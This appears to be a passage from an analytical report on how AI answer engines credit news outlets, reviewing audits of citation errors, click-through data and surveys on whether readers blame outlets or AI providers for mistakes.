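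Xu and colleagues gave the websites invented names, such as factcenter.com, so that the reputations of real outlets would not affect the results. Participants also could not open the pages. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a summary when they don't recognize any of the websites named below it, but not whether a page from a familiar health agency would have made them more cautious about a one-sided summary.

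### What a trusted name adds

A British survey suggests that familiar names matter a great deal. Ipsos, a polling company, questioned 1,000 people for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. In an article for Press Gazette, Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports how trust in an AI answer varied with people's opinion of the source it cited:

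| Opinion of the cited source | Trust in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Completely trusted | more than 90% |
| Neither trusted nor distrusted | about 25% |
| Completely distrusted | about 10% |

Publishers have an interest in this result. Reeves argues that AI companies gain more from publishers than they give back, and that argument is stronger if people believe AI answers because of publishers' names. The survey also shows only a correlation. People who trust established outlets may be more trusting in general, including of AI. To show that the name itself causes the trust, researchers would need to give people the same answer under different names.

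The studies gave people different things to judge, which may explain why these figures seem to conflict with the experiments on logos and the votes on AI answers. A survey question about a trusted source draws attention to the source and may give respondents little else to go on. In the studies by Dias and colleagues, people could also judge the headline, and its plausibility usually matched the publisher's reputation. In Yang's data, nearly all the news outlets were respectable, so their names gave users little reason to prefer one answer to another.

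A familiar name can also make an answer more believable without prompting anyone to check what the outlet published. According to AOP's summary of the same title (2026), the more people trust a source, the more likely they are to accept an AI answer without clicking through to it. If so, people check least often when an answer engine attributes a claim to a trusted outlet, and mistakes in those answers could mislead the most people.

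The last study by Dias and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Naming a mainstream outlet made its implausible headlines more believable, which is reasonable if the outlet published them. But when Google's experimental system reversed the meaning of an article in The Texas Tribune, a reader who recognised and trusted the newspaper's name would have been more likely to believe the false claim than one who ignored it.

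In all these cases, readers use an outlet's reputation to judge a claim. To track which sources are reliable, they also need to judge the outlet by what they later learn about the claim. The sceptics' evidence mostly concerns the first kind of judgment, where the effects are often small. A subscriber who has never paid attention to the logo beside a headline may still cancel after learning that the newspaper invented a story.

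### Learning about outlets over time

None of these experiments followed readers as they saw claims from named outlets, found out which were true and changed their opinions of the outlets. Aslett and colleagues came closest by recording participants' reading habits after the labels disappeared, but NewsGuard had supplied the ratings, so participants did not have to judge the outlets from their mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested whether a bad citation changed trust in the chatbot's answers, but not whether it changed trust in the websites cited. The brand attribution study tested whether people remember an outlet, and the BBC and Ipsos asked people whom they blame for an error, but neither study tracked how trust changes as errors accumulate.

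Testing the erosion claim also requires comparing readers who learn about outlets from merged answers with readers who learn about the same outlets from lists of links or the outlets' own pages. These experiments did not make that comparison. Researchers could invent two outlets, make one right 95% of the time and the other 70%, and tell participants after each claim whether it was true. By the earlier arithmetic, about 20 claims are enough to judge a named outlet correctly 95% of the time, so a perfect reasoner could learn the difference in a single session. The experiment could measure how much worse people do when the names appear only in a row of links, or not at all.

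Immediate feedback would make the task much easier than following the news. If participants still failed to learn from named outlets, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If they learned from named outlets but not from merged answers, critics would have direct evidence that merging prevents learning, but they would still have to show that people learn from named outlets in everyday life.

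## Audits of how answer engines credit their sources

Readers can learn about an outlet from an answer only if the answer credits the outlet for something it published. Researchers test this with audits, asking deployed systems prepared questions and grading the answers. The audits have found six kinds of failure, which harm source tracking in different ways.

| Failure | How it might look in the tap-water example | Effect on source tracking |
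|---|---|---|
| No source | The answer says the water failed a lead test and links to nothing | No outlet gets credit or blame |
| A link but no name | A link leads to the Courier, but the text doesn't mention the paper | Readers must inspect the links to learn who made the claim |
| The wrong outlet | The answer credits the rival paper with the Courier's story | An innocent outlet takes the blame |
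| A copy instead of the original | The answer links to a website that copied the Courier | The copier gets the credit, and its copy looks like a second report |
| A citation that doesn't support the claim | The answer cites national health advice that never mentions the town | Readers judge an outlet by something it didn't publish |
| Missing background | The answer names a local news site but not the water company that runs it | Readers mistake the site for an independent newspaper |

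Some audits add several of these failures together, so their headline figures are hard to compare.

### Answers with no source

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using the web pages that ordinary users see. Of the 2,848 answers, 8.8% had no citation. The share was highest for health questions, at 11.6%. Both shares are much lower than those in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, from a year earlier, although that study used different questions and systems.

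Missing sources are far more common when a model answers from memory. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. For stories from before a model's training data ended, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge, and 92% of those gave no source of any kind. For later stories, accurate answers fell to about a tenth, so most of the knowledge probably came from training.

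The test can't show that the models learned about the events from Canadian newspapers, since news agencies and Wikipedia covered them too. It also can't show that the models could have named their sources. A model that names an outlet from memory may be guessing.

### Links without names

With web search on, the systems Bridgman and Owen tested often linked to news sites but seldom named them in the text. The researchers asked the systems about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. When the question did not ask for sources, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source. Depending on the system, between 1% and 16% of answers named the outlet that had published the original article. Some of the other answers may have drawn on a different outlet's report of the same event.

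Most of the answers also covered enough of an article's distinctive reporting to make following the link less necessary. The share ranged from 54% for ChatGPT to 81% for Gemini.

The systems named the outlet much more often when the question named it and asked for citations. Grok then named it in 74% of answers and Claude in 97%. Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving names out is a design choice. They are probably right, but this result is limited support for their conclusion, because the systems only had to repeat a name from the question.

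The researchers used AI tools at every stage, mainly Claude, which was also one of the systems they tested. This matters more for the judgements of how much of an article an answer covered than for the figures on whether answers named the outlet, since anyone can check whether a text contains an outlet's name.

By the earlier arithmetic, if a false claim could have come from any of eight linked outlets, it raises the chance that the Courier is careless only from 0.50 to 0.54. A link beside the sentence narrows down the possible sources, but only for readers who check where it leads.

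### The wrong outlet

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They graded the 1,600 answers by hand. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "AI Search Has a Citation Problem", the tools answered more than 60% of the questions incorrectly.

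DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Unlike the others, Copilot declined to answer more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined less often. A licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee better results. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had an agreement with OpenAI.

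A fully correct answer needed the right article, publisher and link, so the overall figure does not separate wrong publishers from bad links. Grok 3 had the highest error rate, at 94%, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. The researchers used only excerpts for which Google showed the original among its first three results. Google therefore could not fail, so the test provides little evidence on whether AI tools are worse than ordinary search.

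Invented links can hurt an outlet that has done nothing wrong. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, examined AI answers about the news. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes plausible links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed stories without explanation.

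In another case, Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau had described Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian, but the cited report contained no such description. Viewers who thought the judgement unfair would have blamed Tagesschau.

### A copy instead of the original

The Tow Center also found that some tools linked to republished versions of articles. Perplexity Pro did this for three of ten articles from The Texas Tribune, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a USA Today story through a copy on Yahoo News.

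A licensed copy usually names the original outlet, so readers who open it can still see who did the reporting, but an unauthorised copy may leave the name out. The problem is common enough that an EBU and BBC guide for AI developers lists wrongly credited secondary or syndicated content as a separate type of error.

Paywalls probably make the problem of crediting sources worse. Bridgman and Owen found that answers covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled articles almost as often (64%) as that of free articles (70%). They think the systems usually found the same information on a free site. If so, an outlet that pays for an investigation and charges readers for it may lose the credit to a site that summarised its work.

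None of these audits measured how often answer engines credit copies when answering ordinary questions. The Tow Center gives only examples, and the Canadian figures don't separate copies from independent reports of the same event. This is a serious gap because copies add no evidence of their own.

### Citations that do not support the claim

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

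The 31% includes answers with no source, an unverifiable source, or citations that didn't support their claims. Gemini accounts for much of that figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been 18%.

Finland's broadcaster, Yle, called some of the references "ceremonial citations", meaning they gave an impression of research without backing up the text. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including one about first-class train seats and one about a 2012 mumps outbreak.

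Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Human graders rechecked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 98.

The researchers counted a claim as supported if any of the cited pages backed it up, which was lenient because a reader might have had to search through eight pages to find the passage. But they may also have judged some claims too harshly, because they left out social media posts and videos, which are hard to collect automatically. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram accounted for about 13% of the citations, and some of the claims that seemed to have no source may have come from there.

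The websites cited in AI Overviews had an average credibility of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. However, a source's credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched it, so citing better outlets would not solve the problem of answers misreporting their sources.

Citation problems sound much worse when audits count answers with unsupported claims instead of the unsupported claims themselves. The AI start-up Oumi found that about half of AI Overviews contained claims that the cited pages did not support. This may be consistent with only one claim in nine being unsupported. The median overview makes 12 claims, so if unsupported claims were scattered at random, three-quarters of overviews would contain at least one. The share would be lower if unsupported claims were clustered in certain answers.

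Other systems have done worse when judged claim by claim. In 2025, researchers led by Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce checked answers to 303 questions. According to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, between a quarter and nearly half of the claims in ordinary AI search lacked support, as did 97.5% of those in one research tool's long reports.

An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures are not error rates. But suppose Google's system introduced errors in exactly the 2.7% of claims that its sources contradict. In the earlier model, a false claim attributed to the Courier would then raise the chance that the paper is careless to 0.81, compared with 0.86 for a perfectly faithful engine. On these numbers, leaving out the Courier's name harms readers' learning much more than garbling its claims does.

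Answer engines also draw more on some of the pages they cite than on others. *Answer Bubbles* put 11,000 real search questions to several systems and estimated how much of each answer each cited page supported. AI Overviews drew 5.4 percentage points more on Wikipedia than on the other pages they cited, and 13.8 points less on pages with a negative tone. They also seemed to draw less on short pages, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers scored the pages differently.

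The same study found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer when GPT-4o mini searched the web than when it answered from memory, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews. Expressions of certainty also became rarer, but by less. The study compared AI answers with each other rather than with the cited pages, so its conclusion that answers are less hedged than their sources is an inference.

### Sources without the background readers need

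An answer that names its source correctly can still mislead readers who don't know who is behind that source. In September 2026, NewsGuard, the company whose credibility labels Aslett and colleagues tested, published an audit of seven chatbots. Its election questions concerned 12 American websites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that look like local newspapers but have political ties. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

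A reader who tracks some of Alaska's news outlets by name could easily credit one with another's work. The Juneau Independent reported that American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent is itself a local outlet with no connection to The Alaska Independent.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. Rates for individual chatbots ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each answered only 24 questions, so the ranking is rough. The overall figure also doesn't measure how often voters see such sites, because NewsGuard built its questions around them.

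A month later, Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, reported that ChatGPT was citing another such network in answers about close races for the House of Representatives. Google's products did not promote the sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) says that ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test.

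One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the network, so it would be unreasonable to expect ChatGPT to name the owner, but its answer could have included the site's exclusive focus on one candidate.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of Russian disinformation, found little evidence that publishers of disinformation had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web. Chatbots may have cited Kremlin-linked websites because there were few credible pages on the subject. Credible pages about a little-known candidate for Congress may be similarly scarce, which could lead chatbots to cite partisan sites.

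Readers may also need to know what kind of text an answer relies on. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer quoted one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as if it were news. Because the answer named Radio France, the joke looked like the broadcaster's reporting.

Readers can rarely tell from a link whether a person wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it classified about 16% as written by AI. The share was 27.8% of the pages cited by Copilot and 7.3% of those cited by ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, but if it repeats another AI system's mistake, an answer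 engine may treat it as independent confirmation, as in Kuhle's model of copied research.

Many sources also appear too rarely for readers to learn anything about them. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample, 59.1% of websites were cited only once, as were 56.2% in the sample that Xu and colleagues collected over 40 days. The problem is hardly new, however, since 52.5% of the websites in the ordinary search results also appeared only once.

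### Whether attribution has improved

A 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements in answers from four AI search engines, according to *Answer Bubbles*. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found clear support for 84.6% of the claims in AI Overviews. The gap is large enough to suggest some progress, but it doesn't measure how much, because the two studies examined different systems and defined support differently.

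Two audits compared earlier and later versions of the same products. The BBC graded answers in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025, as part of the EBU study. Oumi, working for the New York Times, used 4,326 searches to test Google's AI Overviews with two generations of the Gemini model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the results of Oumi's test.

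| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| BBC: answers with any significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| BBC: answers with significant accuracy problems | 31% | 25% |
| BBC: number of answers with no direct link to a source | 25 | 1 |
| Oumi: AI Overviews that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Oumi: correct overviews that readers could not verify from the links | 37% | 56% |

The BBC's results improved even though it switched from paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones. Sourcing improved in those three products, while Gemini's rate of significant sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. The BBC compared 362 answers from the first round with 237 from the second, and some of its methods changed between rounds.

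Multiplying the last two rows of Oumi's results shows that the share of overviews that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%. The newer version was correct more often, so a user who only wants the right answer would prefer it, but it would give less help to someone trying to learn which websites are reliable.

Google disputes the test. A spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the test "uses one AI to grade another" and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google also says that SimpleQA, the OpenAI set of factual questions used in the test, contains some wrong answers. Those mistakes would affect the accuracy figures, but they don't readily explain why the links became less useful.

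More recent evidence on chatbots and news is hard to compare with either audit. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, but nearly 36% contained a factual error, so much of the 90% reflects judgements about balance and choice of sources. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a second international round in 2026.

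### Limits of the audits

Several of the organisations behind these audits have a stake in the results. The EBU's members want AI companies to give their journalism more prominent links, and they are pressing regulators to act. NewsGuard charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, a remedy for the problem its audit found. These interests influence which questions an audit asks and which figures it emphasises, but they don't make the findings false.

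In the EBU study, each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". This made it easier for the BBC's journalists to spot misreporting of their own work, but few people ask questions that way. The instruction may have caused some problems by making the assistants stretch unsuitable pages to fit the question, and may have prevented others by steering them away from worse websites.

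Some audits tested different versions of the answer engines from those the public uses. Bridgman and Owen sent their questions to cheaper models through an API, a connection for programmers, although a smaller trial with the companies' best models found no significant differences. *Answer Bubbles* also used an API to test GPT-4o mini, so its results for "Search GPT" may not apply to ChatGPT's website. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the public websites because earlier research had found that answers there can differ from those given through an API.

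The systems also change faster than researchers publish. The EBU tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2025, and by February 2026 Bridgman and Owen were testing GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Even an unchanged system can give different answers. The British fact-checker Full Fact reported in *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* that repeating the same search produced a different overview each time. The Tow Center asked each question only once. This variation makes a ranking based on a few dozen answers unreliable, though an average over a thousand can still be reliable.

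The largest gap in these audits is the lack of a human baseline. Journalists also misquote people, drop qualifications and repeat other outlets' stories without crediting them. None of the audits graded journalists' summaries of the same pages in the same way, so nobody can say whether one unsupported claim in nine is worse than the rate in newspaper summaries.

In the few existing comparisons with ordinary search, AI does fairly well. The websites that AI Overviews cite are more credible on average than those in the results below them, and in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search results did. But a list of links doesn't paraphrase its sources, so it can't be used to judge how accurately an answer engine paraphrases. To set a standard for that, researchers could give reporters the same questions, pages and word limits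 as an answer engine, then mix the two sets of answers and have graders score them without knowing which ones a person wrote.

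## Whether users open the sources, and whom they blame for errors

Readers who don't open a cited page have to trust that it supports the answer and that the answer correctly represents what the outlet published. How much the faults found in the audits harm source tracking therefore depends on how many readers open the pages, and on whom the rest blame when they learn that an answer was wrong.

### Clicks in recorded browsing

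Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. The records contained 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

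The 1% may be slightly too low. Pew's researchers could not see the results pages as people had seen them, so they repeated the searches in April and recorded up to three sources from each summary. They would have missed a click on a fourth source, or on a page that Google had since stopped citing. The comparison between 8% and 15% also has a weakness, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches than for others. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who asks how high a mountain is might not open a website with or without a summary.

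Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and had them use an extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of this group noticed no change or weren't sure if there was one. A second group used Google as normal.

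| Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Agarwal and Sen first found that Google's AI overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Their revised paper, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, puts the reduction at 39.8%. The totals include clicks on the overviews' own links, so those links did not make up for the loss. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. People who clicked through from a page with an overview spent about as long on the website as other visitors did.

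The experiment suggests that the mix of searches did not badly distort Pew's comparison. When overviews were hidden, people clicked almost as often in searches that would have produced one (0.61) as in other searches (0.66). Pew's figures also imply a drop of about 40%, from 15% of visits to 9%, when clicks on both kinds of link are added together. The two studies differ much more on how often people click at all. One likely reason is that Pew counted only the next page a person opened, and only if it matched the results collected in April.

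AI overviews modestly reduce people's opportunities to keep track of sources. Over two weeks, people who saw overviews made about 16 clicks to outside websites from the affected searches, while people who didn't see them made between 23 and 24. Those who saw overviews therefore had seven or eight fewer chances to see an outlet's name on its own page. If people remembered the outlet after 37% of such visits, as in the 2017 British survey, each person would remember about three fewer outlets a fortnight because of overviews. However, the British survey covered only news stories, and just 5% of the AI summaries in Pew's sample linked to news websites, so most of the lost visits would probably have been to other kinds of site.

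Even in the group that never saw overviews, half of all searches ended without a click to an outside website, compared with 60% in the group that saw them. The UCLA Anderson Review cites an industry estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches ended this way in early 2026.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode for every query. These participants clicked on outside websites only 0.36 times per search, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. This result is less reliable than the main comparison because many of them left the study or found ways around the extension. Those who stayed were less satisfied with Google than the other two groups, whose ratings were almost identical. Overviews therefore reduced visits to outlets without making people noticeably more satisfied with their searches.

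In a February 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center found that 60% of American adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes. The share was 72% among people under 30 and 38% among those aged 65 or over. These newer figures don't measure how often people click on the summaries' sources.

### What people say they do

People say they click through to the sources of AI answers far more often than browsing records suggest. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed people in six countries. Among those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week, about 33% said they always or often clicked through to its sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

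These answers are hard to reconcile with Pew's records, although the Reuters Institute considers the two broadly in line. If a third of people clicked even half of the time, people would open a source after at least one answer in six, but Pew found that they did so after one in a hundred. Some respondents may have been thinking of any link on the results page, but Pew recorded those clicks on only 9% of visits.

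Similar doubts apply to chatbots. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that they always or often click through to the original source. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in the British survey by Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link after a particular answer. The share was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. AI Mode users were thus the most likely to say they would click, but people sent to AI Mode in Agarwal and Sen's experiment made the fewest clicks per search.

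Surveys are more useful for learning why people click. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 51% of chatbot users who clicked through wanted more detail, compared with 59% of people who clicked from a search engine. The Decoder reports that 44% of these chatbot users wanted to verify the news and 43% wanted to check the source, and that both motives were less common among users of search engines and social media.

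People who find errors in an answer engine's answers help others less than attentive newspaper readers do. Everyone who buys a newspaper reads the same story, so one reader's complaint can lead to a correction for all of them. An answer engine may give the next person a different answer, and someone who finds an error in one answer has no obvious way to warn the people who read another.

Trust in AI answers and trust in the cited source seem to affect clicking differently. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The researchers suggest that people click to read further rather than to check the answer, although people may also come to trust the answers because they have checked some. In the British survey, about a third of people felt no need to click on a source they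 completely trusted, and about a third felt no need to click on one they completely distrusted. In both cases, people relied on the outlet's existing reputation and learned nothing new about what it had published.

### Judging sources by their names

Researchers have also watched people use citations. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) asked 21 participants, all with a doctorate or studying for one, to think aloud while putting questions to an answer engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat) and then to Google. Some questions came from the participant's own field, and others concerned public debates, such as whether zoos should exist.

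| Average number of sources | Answer engines | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Participant moved the pointer over | 2 | 12 |
| Participant opened | 1 | 4 |

Part of the gap exists because the answer engines showed only 4.3 sources on average. Participants opened about half of the sources they pointed at in an answer engine and about a third in Google, so they did not necessarily care less about each source. But the participants were trained researchers who had been encouraged to click on links, so most people probably open far fewer sources in everyday use.

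All 21 participants mentioned citations that did not match the sentences they accompanied. Twelve complained that supposedly different sources contained the same text, as the Courier's story and its two copies would. People could find these faults only by checking the sources, and 14 participants objected to the extra work. One described what people usually do instead: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

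Participants opened 1.7 sources on average when a question went against their own opinion, compared with 0.5 when it agreed with them. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes a similar pattern in interviews with 53 regular chatbot users in India and the United States. They tended to check an answer if it contradicted what they already thought or if a mistake would have serious consequences, as with legal rights.

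This habit could distort readers' track records for outlets. If people mostly open sources for claims they dislike, they will find more mistakes by the outlets that publish those claims, even if those outlets are no less accurate than others. They will check outlets that tell them what they expect much less often. Newspaper readers have the same bias, but an answer engine gives people a source for every opinion without requiring them to visit any.

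The people interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* typically opened the list of sources or moved the pointer over the links, looked at which websites appeared, and judged the answer accordingly. Most assumed that the answer matched the content of those websites. One person reasoned that they didn't need to check because they could do so at any time. Only one of the 53 wondered how much of an answer came from each source. When people did want to verify an answer, they most commonly asked a second chatbot, which may well have drawn on the same pages.

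Participants in a smaller study by Generative AI in the Newsroom (GAIN), a Northwestern University project, took the same shortcut. They scanned the citations for names such as CNN and The New York Times, often without clicking. Some called trust "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. All 20 participants preferred asking an AI system to going directly to a news publisher. GAIN researcher Nick Hagar described the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026).

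That inference is sound only if the answer repeats what CNN reported. When it does, relying on CNN's reputation is sensible. A participant in *When Should I Trust This?* explained that sources earn credibility when other people have used them for years and found them accurate. Readers who rely on a name benefit from that earlier checking without doing any themselves.

Both interview studies recruited people who already use AI, and neither can show how common these habits are. But the interviews help explain why people might say they value sources and still open so few. These people count reading a trusted outlet's name as checking.

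### Whom people blame

Readers who trust an AI answer because it names a news outlet may feel let down by that outlet when the answer is wrong. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. In May 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,000 British adults aged 16 to 75 and held six workshops with 36 people. Participants saw real news summaries by AI assistants, each containing one of four kinds of error: a wrong fact, an opinion presented as fact, a faulty attribution, or an opinion added by the assistant.

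Ipsos asked both who should make sure that AI answers are accurate and who is to blame for a mistake:

| Party | Should ensure accuracy | Is to blame for an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology | not listed | 20% |
| AI provider | 36% | 18% |
| Government or regulators | 31% | not listed |
| News provider | 23% | 13% |

People put nearly three times as much blame on the technology and its provider together as on the news provider. Ipsos also timed how quickly people agreed or disagreed with statements, treating fast answers as instinctive. On this measure, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

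The 35% is much higher than the 13%, partly because the questions differ. Someone can agree that an outlet bears some responsibility while putting most of the blame on the AI company. People also tend to agree with survey statements. The 13% is a better guide to where blame mainly falls, while the 35% better reflects how many people think an outlet bears some responsibility for text it did not write.

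The workshops suggest that blame depends on the kind of mistake. People usually blamed the AI tool for a wrong date. When an error changed the meaning, for example by misreporting an important figure or presenting an opinion as fact, they put more of the blame on the outlet named in the summary and questioned how it worked. After seeing a faulty summary that cited the BBC, one woman said, "It almost makes me not want to believe the sources that are listed." Another participant thought journalists should review whatever AI systems write from their reports, but newsrooms cannot review answers they never see.

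This rule of thumb is a poor guide to who made the mistake. Newspapers sometimes print wrong dates, and answer engines sometimes change an article's meaning, as Google's did with The Texas Tribune's article on abortion. A reader who follows the rule would excuse the newspaper for its own wrong date and blame the newspaper for the engine's distortion.

The AI assistants had introduced all of the errors in the workshops, so the study didn't test whether people would blame an outlet for a false story that an assistant had repeated correctly. Since most people blamed the AI or its provider, some outlets might escape blame they deserve.

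### How strong the evidence on blame is

The BBC has an interest in these results because it wants AI companies to represent its journalism accurately and has criticised them when they don't. It published the survey alongside the public broadcasters' audit of AI answers. Ipsos carried out the survey, and the 13% figure is less dramatic than a sponsor might have hoped for. The report emphasises the 35% figure and the damage to news brands more than its comparison of the parties justifies.

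The survey also covers only one country, whose public broadcaster is unusually well known. People who have followed the BBC for decades may forgive it for one strange sentence. A single bad answer could do more harm to a local paper that readers had never heard of, or no harm if they forgot the paper's name.

Most of the figures are people's predictions of how they would react. In the survey, 84% expected that a wrong fact would greatly affect how much they trusted a summary written by AI, and 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news after learning that summaries can contain mistakes. Yet well over half of the people CNTI interviewed remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot and kept using it. Few could describe a particular mistake. They gently corrected the chatbot and tried again, but were not as patient with news articles. If that attitude is common,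 people may say they blame the AI more but take longer to regain their trust in news outlets.

The survey could have tested part of this. Ipsos randomly told half of the respondents that journalists had checked the summary and found errors, while the other half saw only the summary. Comparing the two groups' trust in the outlet named in the summary would have shown whether exposing an AI error damages that outlet. The report gives no such comparison, although it records an 11 percentage point rise in instinctive distrust of AI news summaries once people knew about mistakes. Its claim that errors harm the named source rests on the workshops and on questions about responsibility.

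The warning may also have reduced the blame outlets received, because people learned from it that the AI response had misreported its sources or contained some other error. Someone who discovers a false answer in ordinary life gets no such explanation and has to guess who was responsible, so people might blame outlets more than they did in the survey.

No published randomised experiment seems to measure how much an error in an AI answer reduces trust in the outlet the answer names, but one would be feasible. In late 2024, The Washington Post randomly showed AI answers to some of the people who searched its website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed data on 37,561 of them to study what they went on to read. A similar experiment could measure the loss of trust by including known errors and later asking readers how much they trust the outlet.

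### Lost blame and misplaced blame

People who get an outlet's reporting through an answer engine can misjudge the outlet in two ways. If the Courier's story about lead was false and the neighbour blames only the answer engine, the Courier's reputation does not suffer for its mistake. If the Courier correctly reported that the water was safe, but the engine attributed another town's failed test to it, the neighbour may wrongly decide that the Courier is careless.

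An outlet gains less from accuracy when readers don't blame it for its errors, as the earlier calculation about the £200 check showed. Checking its stories doesn't protect the Courier from being blamed for errors it didn't make. The more careful an outlet is, the larger the share of such errors among all those attributed to it.

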